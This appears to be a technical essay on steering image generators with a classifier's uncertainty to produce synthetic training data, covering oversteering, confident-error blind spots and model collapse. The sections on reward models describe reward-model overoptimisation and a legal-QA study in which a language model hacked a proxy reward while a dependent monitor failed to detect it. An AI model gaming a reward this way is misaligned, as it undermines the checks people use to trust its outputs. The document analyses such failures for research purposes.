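| Guidance weight | Accuracy with entropy | Accuracy with the Epistemic Head | Accuracy with energy |
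| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 76.1 | 76.8 | 78.8 |
| 10 | 81.6 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| 50 | 80.9 | 82.0 | 78.9 |
| 200 | 74.9 | 79.1 | 76.7 |

With entropy as the steering signal, accuracy rises 5.5 points between weights of 1 and 10, barely changes up to 50, and then falls 6 points by 200. The evaluation set has 3,669 photographs, which gives each figure a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the difference between 10 and 50 could be sampling error. The drop at 200 is too large for sampling error to explain, although the paper doesn't report how much accuracy varies between training runs for this table. The three signals have different scales, so the same weight doesn't produce the same amount of steering for each.

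The table has no row for a weight of zero, so it doesn't show whether steering at 200 is worse than not steering. Ordinary prompted pictures gave 57.9% on the same task, far below 74.9%, but that baseline used different prompts (including requests for oil paintings and pencil sketches) and generated all its pictures in advance.

The team apparently tuned the weight, like the number of heads, on the same photographs it used for its reported results, since the best figure in each column is the main Pets result for that signal. It reused the Pets settings on the other datasets, so those results are better evidence that the chosen weight works.

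Deliberate Practice has a zero-weight run. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues trained four classifiers on ImageNet-100, all with the same final number of synthetic pictures:

| Guidance weight | Real validation accuracy | Accuracy on separate real images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 61.58 | 63.09 |
| 0.03 | 66.70 | 68.00 |
| 0.05 | 68.04 | 69.25 |
| 0.07 | 66.88 | 68.66 |

Even the strongest steering here beats no steering by more than five points. When the steering strength rises from 0.05 to 0.07, the score falls by 1.2 points on the validation images but by only 0.6 on the much larger separate set, and the results again don't include the spread between runs. On its own, this drop would be weak evidence of oversteering.

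The rise and fall in the comparison of pruning with guidance is further evidence of this. At the extreme, pruning kept only one picture in 18. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues write that the likely cause of the fall is "high-entropy but harmful outliers". They don't report a count of such pictures, but their explanation matches the table of broken pictures above.

The paper's theory suggests that outliers may not fully explain the drop in accuracy. In its mathematical model, every label is correct and no example is broken, yet accuracy still falls when too many examples are pruned. One plausible reason is that a training set made up almost entirely of borderline cases represents other cases poorly. In the experiment, 130,000 ordinary pictures stayed in the training set, which should have softened this effect.

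### Reward models show the same curve

Language-model researchers have studied this rise and fall in more detail. Developers train a reward model on human comparisons of answers, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* replaced the human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model and tracked its score, treated as the true score, alongside the proxy score from the trained reward model. The true score first grew like the square root of the distance between the trained language model and the original, then stalled or fell. Distance here means KL divergence, which compares the two models' output probabilities. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) found that larger proxy reward models led to higher true scores, while the size of the language model made little difference across the two sizes tested.

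Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of human feedback to this picture. They prove, for a simplified model, that

gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the allowed divergence, M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise the ceiling, and with a real proxy it may lower the true reward. More data raises the ceiling very slowly. With p = 1, increasing M from 3,000 to 300,000 raises it by 24%.

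Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation. They compare the whole process to picking the best of many normally distributed values using noisy feedback, which is close to the value-plus-noise model above.

If the result also holds for steered pictures, the right guidance weight depends on how much the steering model has already learned. A classifier trained on five pictures of trains could support only gentle steering on trains, and stronger steering would mostly amplify the classifier's noise. Neither central paper tests this inference. Hayden and colleagues report that a single weight worked across classes, datasets and training epochs, which is mild evidence that the right weight doesn't depend strongly on how much the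 model has learned.

Over-optimising a reward model can also do more damage than over-steering, because it changes the language model's behaviour directly, whereas an over-steered picture is one bad training example among thousands. This may be why accuracy on Pets fell by only a few points. However, a reward model can be retrained on new human feedback. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that doing this repeatedly slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time. The steering loop also updates its signal, because the classifier keeps training, but no person supplies new labels.

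### What goes wrong in the pictures

At moderate weights, Hayden and colleagues' pictures show more extreme views, with objects partly hidden or cut off by the frame. Real photographs are often difficult in the same ways. A picture of a cat half hidden behind a sofa is good training material, but if the sofa hides the cat completely, the label "cat" is wrong.

The label can also stop matching the image even when the animal is clearly visible. If the prompt asks for a beagle, the easiest way to raise the classifier's entropy may be to lengthen the ears and shorten the legs until the dog partly resembles a basset hound. The image is still labeled "beagle" no matter how much the dog changes.

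Whether such a picture helps depends on where the classifier's own boundary lies:

- If the classifier hesitates over dogs that are plainly beagles, the steered pictures show beagles, the labels are right, and training on them corrects the weakness.
- If the classifier accepts some basset hounds as beagles, steering has to go beyond the true border between the breeds before the classifier starts to hesitate. The pictures then show basset hounds with the label "beagle", and training on them reinforces the error.

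The same signal and the same weight can have either effect, and the entropy reading looks the same in both.

Some pictures end up between classes, showing a dog that an expert couldn't assign to either breed. Any single label is then arbitrary, and training on it teaches the classifier to be overconfident. Entropy is an especially poor guard against such pictures because the classifier's prediction should have high entropy when a picture is truly ambiguous. Tests filtered for difficulty have a related problem, since human annotators often disagree about the examples that remain.

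The signal can also rise because of artefacts, such as textures or distortions that confuse this particular classifier and would never appear in a photograph. This may be what happened with Universal Guidance, whose pictures stopped resembling the training data. It runs an extra optimisation inside each of its repeated refinements. This suggests that steering strength depends on more than the guidance weight, since many small corrections can add up to a large one. However, the evidence is a set of example images, so it doesn't show how often each method fails.

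Neither central paper measures how much of the decline comes from wrong labels, ambiguity or artefacts. A fairly cheap experiment could separate these causes. People who haven't seen the prompts would label a few hundred pictures at each steering weight, and researchers would retrain the model without the mislabelled ones. If accuracy at the highest weight recovered, wrong labels would be the main cause.

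### A safeguard that relies on the steering model

Hayden and colleagues write that the pictures reliably match their labels as long as the weight is not too high. To find such a weight, they require the intended class's probability to be lower than in unguided pictures but still "well above zero". They also require a higher steering signal.

Both numbers come from the steering model. A low probability for "beagle" could mean a beagle that is hard to recognize or a basset hound with the wrong label. If the classifier has misplaced the boundary between the breeds, the safeguard will repeat the mistake.

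When entropy is the signal, the two requirements also overlap heavily. Entropy is highest when the classifier assigns every class the same probability, which is 2.7% with 37 breeds. Raising entropy therefore tends to lower the intended class's probability without bringing it to zero, whatever the picture shows. The safeguard would catch pictures that the classifier confidently assigns to another breed, but those have low entropy, so the steering already mostly avoids them.

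An average probability can also hide differences between pictures. If it falls from 0.75 to 0.25, every picture might be at 0.25, or a third might still be at 0.75 while the rest have dropped to about 0 and no longer belong to the class.

The safeguard is weakest when the classifier is least accurate. On Pets, the classifier that steered the first batch had not yet been trained on any synthetic data and was right on only 6.8% of real photographs. The general-purpose CLIP model reached 85.4% without any training on the dataset. CLIP would also have made errors, but it was much more reliable for checking whether a picture still showed the right breed.

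Hayden and colleagues also checked steered pictures against real ones using FID, precision and recall. Precision is roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, and recall is roughly how much of the real variety the generated set covers. Steered pictures were closer to real pictures of the same class than real pictures of different classes were to each other.

This comparison adds some evidence because it does not depend on the steering model, and it makes a wholesale breakdown unlikely. But it is an easy test to pass, because most pairs of ImageNet classes look nothing alike. Steered pictures labelled "beagle" could show basset hounds and still be much closer to real beagles than jellyfish are to forklifts. These measures also describe whole sets of pictures, so they could miss a minority of wrong labels. A comparison with unguided pictures of the same class, or between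 pairs of similar breeds, would have been more demanding.

The improvement on real photographs is the better evidence for the chosen weights, because it shows that the pictures help on balance even if some of their labels are wrong.

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) shows how a check can fail when it measures the same features as the training target. Sahoo and Shenk trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions, using a reward based on citations, legal jargon and length, but not correctness. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mostly because the model stopped giving an answer in the required form.

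Sahoo and Shenk had designed a score to detect this kind of problem by measuring how lawyerly an answer looks. The score rose from 0.836 to 0.982 during training, and nearly all answers ended up near the maximum, so it could no longer separate good answers from bad. It used the same three features as the reward and depended almost entirely on length, which training also increased most. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must be structurally independent of the proxy it monitors. The safeguard in Longtail Guidance doesn't meet that standard, because the probability of the intended class and the entropy both come from the same classifier's output.

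Independence from the steering signal didn't make a check reliable either. Another of their checks tested whether citations had a plausible format, and all 12 case names it extracted after training passed, including some that look like garbled versions of real cases. FID is also separate from the steering signal, but it is too coarse to find the errors that matter most.

The study covers one model and one training run, and part of the collapse may be mechanical. Answers grew until they hit a limit of 256 tokens (word fragments), which could have cut off the final line, where the "yes" or "no" belonged. Whether or not this happened, the lawyerly score became uninformative, but comparing the answers with known correct ones did reveal the problem. Over the second half of training, the reward averaged 1.02 while the correctness score averaged 0.03, about what the model would get by guessing or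 not answering.

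## Errors the steering signal cannot detect

Strong steering causes damage where the signal is high. Steering also fails when the steering model is confident but wrong about an input, because the signal is then low. It produces no extra pictures for such inputs, however carefully the team tunes the guidance weight.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) calls a model's confident mistakes "unknown unknowns" and its low-confidence mistakes "known unknowns". In the paper's example, a training set contains black dogs, white cats and brown cats. Colour alone separates the classes, so a model can learn to use colour and ignore noses and whiskers. It then confidently labels a white dog "cat". Active learning, in which a model chooses the examples that people label, is designed for known unknowns, and the paper argues that it can't discover unknown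 unknowns.

*Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) objects to counting every mistake above some confidence threshold as an unknown unknown. A model that is 95% confident and right 95% of the time makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 such predictions, and those mistakes don't indicate a fault. The paper instead looks for groups of inputs on which a model makes more mistakes than its confidence implies. In an extreme case, a classifier's confidence on white dogs is near 100% and its accuracy is near zero.

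A model can also be confident about inputs unlike anything in its training data. If a linear classifier with two classes gives an input a score of 1, the corresponding probability is 73%. Multiplying every feature of that input by five raises the score to 5 and the probability to 99.3%. The entropy falls from 0.58 to 0.04, even if no training example was that large. Deep networks are more complicated, but *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis, Spadon and colleagues, 2026) describes them as "routinely confidently wrong" on inputs from outside their training distribution.

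### A worked example

Suppose the production model's inputs fall into three groups, and steering raises accuracy on the uncertain group from 50% to 90% without affecting the others.

| Group | Share of inputs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors per 10,000 before | Errors per 10,000 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 88% | 98% | 98% | 176 | 176 |
| Uncertain | 8% | 50% | 90% | 400 | 80 |
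| Confidently wrong | 4% | 0% | 0% | 400 | 400 |
| All | 100% | 90.2% | 93.4% | 976 | 656 |

The loop has removed a third of the errors, but the confidently wrong group now accounts for 61% of those that remain, up from 41%. Even perfect accuracy on the uncertain group would raise overall accuracy to only 94.2%.

This also changes where the team should look for errors. Before steering, labeling 500 examples from the uncertain group would reveal about 250 errors, while labeling a random sample of 500 confident predictions would reveal about 31. That is a good reason to start with the uncertain group. After steering, 500 labels in the formerly uncertain group would reveal only about 50 errors, while the same number in a random sample of confident predictions would still reveal about 31, including 22 from the blind spot.

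Steering can also reduce the share of pictures that come from the blind spot. Suppose the unguided generator draws the three groups in the same proportions as in the table, and the entropy is 1.03 for the uncertain group and 0.11 for the others. Deliberate Practice's ideal sampler weights each picture by e raised to the power of the guidance weight times the entropy. With a guidance weight of 2, the uncertain group's share rises from 8% to 35%, and the blind spot's share falls from 4% to 2.8%. With a guidance weight of 5, the shares are 90% and 0.45%, so a batch of 10,000 pictures would contain about 45 from the blind spot, compared with 400 without steering.

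Those lost pictures could have been useful, because their labels come from the prompt. When the generator draws a white dog for "a photo of a dog", the training set gains a correctly labelled example of an image the classifier gets wrong. Real guidance may remove fewer of these pictures than the ideal sampler would, since the entropy gradient almost vanishes when a classifier is nearly certain. With three classes, going from 98% to 99.9% certainty cuts the gradient on the leading class's score about twelvefold. Some white dogs might pass through unchanged, while others, on which the classifier is a little less sure, might come out with darker fur because that raises the entropy.

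The three groups are invented, and real ones would affect each other. Learning about noses from grey dogs might help with white dogs too. Steering could also harm the ordinary group, and a drop there from 98% to 94.4% would cancel the whole gain.

### How well confidence predicts errors

Researchers often score an uncertainty signal by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher signal than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.74 for confidence alone, averaged over eight clinical findings. Adding uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout raised it to 0.77.

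A signal can score in this range and still have a complete blind spot. In the three-group example, a signal that is high on the uncertain group and low everywhere else has an AUROC of 0.68, although it misses every error in the confidently wrong group. A single average score can't show whether a signal is mildly unreliable everywhere or works well except on white dogs.

*Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) examines high-confidence failures in VGGT, which reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs. The study used difficult pairs of photographs, such as an aerial view matched with a view from the ground. VGGT failed on 12.2% of the pairs in the half where it was most confident. Lower confidence was associated with more failures over the whole benchmark, but within each of four bands of similar confidence, the AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance.

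They also trained a probe, a small model that predicts failure from VGGT's internal features, and its AUROC within the bands was 0.82 to 0.92. The features therefore contained information about failures that the confidence score left out, so a better signal might find some blind spots without any change to the production model. However, a probe normally has to learn from known failures, so someone must first find enough of them by other means. It also can't recover information that the features don't contain.

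### Why several heads can share one mistake

Disagreement between heads seems better at finding confident errors, because two confident heads can contradict each other, but it misses errors where all the heads confidently choose the same wrong class. According to *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026), heads that start from different weights can still learn nearly the same rule, because they share the same network features, labels and training objective.

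Gillis and colleagues measured the effect on a small image network by comparing ten heads, trained with a penalty for having similar weights, with ten separately trained networks. The variance in predictions was 0.00005 between the heads and 0.0221 between the separate networks, about 400 times as much. Penalising similar activations instead of similar weights raised the variance between heads to 0.0093.

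But increasing disagreement didn't reliably make it a better signal. On the small network, the AUROC for recognising images from unfamiliar but similar classes fell from 0.64 to 0.59 with the new penalty. In a similar comparison on a stronger network, it rose from 0.84 to 0.86, but too strong a penalty made detection much worse. Disagreement is useful only if it occurs on the right inputs, and forcing heads apart doesn't guarantee that.

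The Epistemic Head in Longtail Guidance partly avoids this collapse because its oracle loss trains only one head on each picture, but all its heads still depend on features from one shared network. Suteu and Şerban (2026), in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, explain that ensemble members that share a network can differ in how much they rely on a feature, but not in which features they learn. If the shared network encodes fur colour and discards the shape of the nose, every head has to classify the white dog by its colour. Gillis and colleagues call the severe form "feature collapse", in which a network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones. No set of heads can distinguish inputs that have the same features.

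Suteu and Şerban's method shares almost all its weights between ensemble members, and its results fit this account. On a pretrained ImageNet model, it was well calibrated but had an AUROC (times 100) of 78.0 at detecting unfamiliar images that resemble ImageNet's, compared with 79.0 for a single model and 80.2 for an ensemble of separately fine-tuned copies. The differences are small, but a weight-sharing ensemble that detects unfamiliar images no better than a single model adds little as a steering signal.

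Hayden and colleagues' results are the main counterevidence. The Epistemic Head picked out rare or misclassified photographs better than an independent ensemble did. The team also found that the classifier was unusually inaccurate on the tenth of images with the highest signal. A high signal therefore often indicates a problem, but these results don't show whether the classifier is reliable when the signal is low. To find out, the team would have to examine the errors among the images with the lowest signal.

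Training fully separate networks removes the shared features but not the shared data. Five networks trained only on black dogs could all learn the colour rule. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that independently trained networks had different weights but computed nearly the same function, and that they still agreed on shifted data where their errors grew. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, reports that disagreement can also shrink as models get larger. One possible explanation is that a large network already behaves like an average of many smaller ones, so several large networks give similar averages.

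### How far the selector is from the truth

The mathematical model in Deliberate Practice lets us calculate how many errors a selector misses. In the simplest version, inputs are random points whose coordinates follow independent bell curves. A true direction, w₀, defines the boundary between positive and negative points. The selector, which is the model that chooses training examples, has its own direction, w_s, and keeps only points close to the boundary that w_s defines. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues treat this rule as a simpler stand-in for selecting by entropy.

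The alignment between the two is

ρ = (w_s · w₀) / (|w_s| · |w₀|),

which is the cosine of the angle between them. If ρ is 1, the selector is always right, and if ρ is 0, it does no better than a coin toss. Seen in the plane that contains both directions, the two boundaries are lines that cross at the origin. The selector is wrong in the two wedges between the lines, so

share of inputs on which they disagree = arccos(ρ) / 180°.

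At ρ = 0.9, the angle is 25.8° and they disagree on about 14% of inputs. How often they disagree also depends on the distance g from the selector's boundary, measured in standard deviations:

chance of disagreement at distance g = Φ(−g · ρ / √(1 − ρ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. At ρ = 0.9, the chance is 50% on the boundary, 15% at half a standard deviation and 2% at one. The table assumes that the selector keeps the 20% of inputs closest to its boundary.

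| Alignment ρ | Inputs on which selector and truth disagree | Share of those inputs that the selector keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28% |

A worse selector finds a smaller share of its own errors. Selection is clearly useful at ρ = 0.9, where the selector is wrong on about 40% of the inputs it keeps and only 8% of those it discards. But 44% of its errors are among the discarded inputs, and this share rises to 72% at ρ = 0.5.

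These numbers depend on correct labels. In the theory, w₀ labels every example, so the labels of the kept examples can differ from the selector's predictions and correct its errors. If the selector supplied the labels, they would always match its predictions, and training would only reinforce its boundary.

The theory also understates blind spots. It assumes evenly spread inputs and straight boundaries, so errors become steadily rarer as the selector becomes more confident. It can't represent a dense cluster of errors far from the selector's boundary, such as white dogs would form.

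### Would another model steer better?

A stronger outside model may not be a better choice to steer with, even if the production model can't detect its own confident errors. The best evidence for this is Hayden and colleagues' comparison on flowers, in which CLIP and the classifier had similar overall accuracy but their per-class accuracies differed by about 34 percentage points.

The two models probably differ less in what they can recognise than the gap suggests. The test set has 1,632 photographs in 102 classes, or about 16 per class, so chance alone could produce an average difference of up to about 13 points between two equally good models. CLIP was also not trained on this dataset and had to match each photograph to the name of a flower, so it could fail on an easily recognised flower just because the name was unfamiliar. Chance and unfamiliar names are unlikely to explain the whole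 gap.

The same difference also makes a second model useful for finding blind spots. If CLIP and the classifier confidently give different answers for a photograph, at least one of them is wrong, and a person can check which. This could expose a white dog even though neither model is uncertain. It would be reasonable to steer the generator with the production model and search for blind spots with a different one, though this would still miss any errors the two models share.

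### Searching for confident errors

Lakkaraju and colleagues search with the help of an "oracle", usually a person who can supply the true label. Their method goes as follows:

1. Collect the inputs that the model confidently assigned to one important class.
2. Divide them into groups with similar features and similar confidence.
3. Have the oracle label one input from each group.
4. Choose the next group by adding its past rate of discovered errors to a bonus for groups with few labels so far.
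5. Label a random input from that group, update the rates and repeat until the budget runs out.

The bonus keeps the search from settling too early on the first group that contains an error. The method also gives older results less weight, because each error found in a group leaves fewer to find. The search relies on confident errors being clustered, as white dogs would be, and on the available features describing the cluster. If nothing in the data separates white dogs from cats, the search is no better than picking at random.

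*Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024) connects this kind of search to data generation. Crowdworkers or a language model find confident errors, extend them to similar unseen cases, and generate synthetic training data for both. This reduced the number of highly confident mistakes. The generator can still produce the data in bulk, but the targets are no longer chosen by the production model's uncertainty.

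### What the generator can't draw

The generator also creates a blind spot, because Deliberate Practice's ideal sampler only reweights pictures that the generator can already produce. A picture that the generator can't produce stays at probability zero, however uncertain the classifier would be about it. If the generator produces a certain kind of scene once in a million pictures, and steering makes it six times as common, it would still appear only about once in 170,000 pictures.

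The results on real photographs suggest that such gaps matter. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues' classifier, trained on 9.1 million generated pictures, reached 55.1% on ImageNet, while one trained on 1.3 million real photographs reached 82.6%. Wrong labels and differences in style probably explain part of the 27.5-point difference.

The gap also depends on the kind of picture. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard for classifiers, the score was 13.4% with generated data and 29.4% with real data. But generated data did better on sketches (36.0% compared with 32.5%) and artistic renditions (57.2% compared with 44.6%). Generated data can evidently supply variety that a photograph collection lacks but still give worse results on difficult photographs, which are closer to what a car's camera records.

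Hayden and colleagues found that accuracy eventually stopped improving as they kept generating data and training on it. They leave open whether a more capable generator would delay this. A better generator could fill some of its own gaps, but it wouldn't raise the entropy of the classifier's prediction when the classifier confidently labels a white dog as a cat.

### Passing the data to a successor

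Datasets often outlast models. A team might steer an image generator with this year's classifier and use the images next year to train a successor with a different design. The images target the old model's uncertainties, which the new one may not share.

The closest evidence comes from active learning. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) had one model select text examples for labelling and then trained a different model on them. For text classification, they tested every pairing of a support vector machine, a convolutional network and an LSTM (a type of network that reads text in sequence) on four datasets, with up to three selection rules. They compared the results with training on the same number of random examples, and averaged each figure over ten runs.

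Models trained on examples they had selected themselves beat random selection in 60.9% of the reported results, compared with 37.5% when a different model had selected the examples. In one of the worst cases, a convolutional network scored 65.2% on customer reviews with examples chosen by a committee of LSTMs, against 74.1% with random examples and 74.9% with examples chosen by a committee of similar networks.

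In named entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, places and organisations in text, selected data generally helped both the model that chose it and the other model. The damage seen in text classification therefore does not occur in every task. On one dataset, a simple statistical tagger scored 77.6 when trained on random examples, 78.7 on examples chosen by a neural network and 79.1 on examples it chose itself.

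Those models are now old, and later work on pretrained language models was more favourable. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, repeated the test with BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Using four text datasets and three selection methods, they tested 72 combinations in which one model chose the data and another learned from it, and ran each combination 20 times. Each selecting model acquired 1,500 labels in batches of 50.

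Over the whole process, the transferred data did better than random selection in 40 of 72 combinations, made no clear difference in 15 and did worse in 17. Leaving out the first 500 labels changed the counts to 56, 11 and 5. When the same model selected the data and learned from it, the data helped in 25 of 36 combinations over the whole process, so data still helped less often when it was transferred to a different model.

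Entropy, the signal that Deliberate Practice uses, was the riskiest selection method early on. It hurt the receiving model in 11 of 24 combinations, or 3 of 24 without the first 500 labels. BADGE, which selects for both uncertainty and variety, hurt in only 2 of 24. Jelenić and colleagues suspect that entropy first picks many similar examples from one stretch of the decision boundary, and that different models start on different stretches. With enough labels, the selections would cover most of the boundary and the order would matter less. In support of this, transfer worked better when the two models would have selected similar examples in a similar order, although the correlations between mismatch and benefit were weak (−0.11 to −0.38).

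Deliberate Practice offers more recent evidence that difficulty depends on the model and even on its stage of training. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues looked at generated pictures that their classifier got wrong when they added the pictures to the training set. Earlier versions of the classifier had made fewer errors on those pictures, even though they had never trained on them. If difficulty changes this much within one training run, it may differ at least as much between two model designs.

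Steered pictures could transfer worse than the text examples in these studies. In active learning, people label real examples, so the main risk is an unrepresentative selection. A steered picture may also have the wrong label, or contain a texture that confused only the old classifier and is no use for training the new one. The selection could also be more lopsided. In the three-group example, a guidance weight of 5 reduces the share of ordinary pictures from 88% to 10%. The old model had already learned those cases, but a successor trained from scratch would need them. Both central methods protect against this by mixing steered pictures with other data, but a team that passes on only the steered pictures would lose that protection.

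## What repeated rounds do, and how this differs from training on a model's own outputs

Teams usually run the steering loop more than once. Later rounds can repair earlier mistakes or make them worse, depending largely on the labels.

Fybish and Susnjak distinguish self-negating feedback loops from self-fulfilling ones. When a hospital's model predicts that a patient will return soon after discharge, staff may arrange extra care that prevents the return, so the prediction negates itself. When a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the prediction comes true. The steering signal is self-negating by design, because high entropy on some kind of picture leads to more training on it, which lowers the entropy. The steering then moves on to other pictures, whether or not the errors have fallen too.

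### A three-round example

Suppose a classifier has only two classes, train and tram, and has trouble with three kinds of photograph:

- It is undecided about half-hidden trains. The generator draws these correctly when asked for a train.
- It is undecided about sleek modern trams. The generator often draws one when asked for a train, so these pictures carry the label "train".
- It is 98% sure that trains covered in graffiti are trams. Entropy is low there, so the steering produces no such pictures.

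Suppose also that each round of training triples the odds of the new pictures' label. The table shows the probability the classifier gives to the right class.

| | Half-hidden trains | Modern trams | Entropy (the same for both) | Graffiti trains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 2% |
| Round 1 | 75% | 25% | 0.56 | 2% |
| Round 2 | 90% | 10% | 0.33 | 2% |
| Round 3 | 96% | 4% | 0.15 | 2% |

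Entropy falls equally for the half-hidden trains and the modern trams, although the classifier is getting better at the trains and worse at the trams. By the third round, the steering is therefore unlikely to target either. The classifier was once uncertain about modern trams, which made the problem easy to find. It now misclassifies them with high confidence, so the loop has created a new blind spot.

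The effect would be weaker in real training, because correctly labelled photographs of trams would counteract the mislabelled pictures. Longtail Guidance keeps such photographs in its training set, but Deliberate Practice has none. Both methods also keep the pictures from earlier rounds, which helps the classifier keep recognising half-hidden trains but also preserves the mislabelled trams.

### Longtail Guidance over 300 epochs

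Hayden and colleagues tested whether they could keep improving a classifier by generating more data. After the usual 100 epochs, they continued training to epoch 300 and added a new batch of synthetic pictures as large as the real training set every five epochs. For Oxford Pets, this increased the total from about 110,000 synthetic pictures to about 258,000.

| Dataset | Accuracy after 100 epochs | After 200 | After 300 |
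| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caltech101 (everyday objects) | 71.5 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Stanford Cars | 85.1 | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| Oxford Flowers | 90.9 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Oxford Pets | 82.0 | 82.1 | 82.2 |
| Average | 82.4 | 83.3 | 83.3 |

Most of the gain came from Caltech101 and Flowers between epochs 100 and 200. In the last 100 epochs, 20 more batches raised only the Pets score, by 0.1 points, or about four photographs. Accuracy did not fall on any dataset, which is mildly reassuring, although an average could hide a drop in a group like the modern trams. No run continued to epoch 200 without new pictures, so some of the earlier gain may have come from longer training.

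A plateau like this could have several causes. The generator may have run out of useful pictures, the classifier may have reached its capacity, or the signal may no longer pick out anything worth learning. Three experiments would help tell these apart:

- **Train a larger classifier on the same accumulated pictures.** If it does clearly better, capacity was a limit.
- **Replace the next steered batch with unguided pictures.** If they help just as much, the signal has stopped being informative. The remaining errors on real photographs would then probably have low entropy.
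- **Replace the next steered batch with newly labelled real photographs that have equally high entropy.** If accuracy starts rising again, the generator's pictures or their labels were the limit. Having people check the labels of a few hundred generated pictures would help separate those two.

The photographs are probably not the main obstacle. The general-purpose CLIP model scored 82.1% on Caltech101 without training on it, so many of the photographs the classifier still gets wrong should be recognisable.

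### Model collapse is a different loop

The best-known warning about repeated training on synthetic data concerns generators that learn from their own output. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the 2024 result of Shumailov and colleagues, in which rare events in the original data vanish and the model's behaviour narrows. Researchers call this model collapse.

Chance alone can make rare content disappear. Suppose one picture in 10,000 shows a train, and each new generator learns from 10,000 pictures drawn by the previous one. Even if every generator reproduced the frequencies in its training set perfectly, there would be a 37% chance that the first new generator's training set contained no trains. In that case, neither it nor its successors would ever draw one. The chance that trains have disappeared rises to 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. Real generators also add other errors.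 *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists imperfect training and limits on what a model can represent as sources of error, along with finite samples.

Much depends on whether new data replace the old data or join them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) are the standard reference for this distinction, and *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) describes the difference in behaviour as sharp. A simple case shows why. Suppose each model has to learn only an average from n data points with variance s², and then generates n new points around its estimate. If each new batch replaces the last one, every generation adds a fresh error, and after T generations

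error variance = T · s² / n.

If the batches accumulate, the batch at generation t makes up only 1/t of the data, so its error counts for less:

error variance = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/T²) · s² / n.

The sum in brackets never exceeds 1.65. After 100 generations, replacement has multiplied the original error variance by 100, and accumulation by about 1.6.

But accumulation can preserve only what the original data contained. If the first 10,000 real pictures included no trains, keeping those pictures would not supply any. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* also notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

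Researchers disagree about how much real data is enough, partly because they measure different things:

- *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable in a simple bell-curve model if synthetic data fully replace real data, and argues that even 1% real data changes the picture.
- *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) gives an example in which the generated distribution keeps spreading out even though 10% of each round's data is fresh and real.
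- *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

The word "collapse" also varies in meaning. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses it for a model that does much worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. By that standard, the Deliberate Practice classifier showed a form of collapse from the start, since a classifier trained on far fewer real photographs did much better on ImageNet. But the Deliberate Practice classifier's accuracy was still rising with more data, so it was not getting worse from one round to the next.

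The generator in Longtail Guidance stays frozen, so it doesn't lose the tails of its distribution as a model repeatedly trained on its own outputs can. If the unguided generator draws a train once in 10,000 pictures in round one, it still does so in round ten. The steering also pushes towards unusual pictures, which repeated resampling tends to lose. *SIGMA* (2026) distinguishes loops in which only the training data change between generations from loops in which each model also inherits the previous one's weights. The classifier in Longtail Guidance is in the second kind of loop, but the generator is in neither, because its weights and training data stay fixed. The theory of model collapse therefore doesn't predict that Longtail Guidance will fail, so the stable accuracy over 300 epochs is not evidence against the theory.

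This protection would end if a team fine-tuned the generator on the steered pictures. Steering a generator that had already learned the distribution of Deliberate Practice's ideal sampler would apply the entropy weighting a second time. If the entropies stayed the same, three rounds at a weight of 2 would equal one round at a weight of 6. In the earlier example with three groups of inputs, the blind spot's share of the pictures would fall from 4% to 0.2%. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* mentions a related finding, that biased selection can speed up collapse.

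Outside verification is the other main protection. *SynthSentry* (2026) reviews several forms, such as filtering synthetic data with a reliable check or training with known correct answers. It points out that the remedies for collapse assume the developer controls the loop, knows the generator or has labels.

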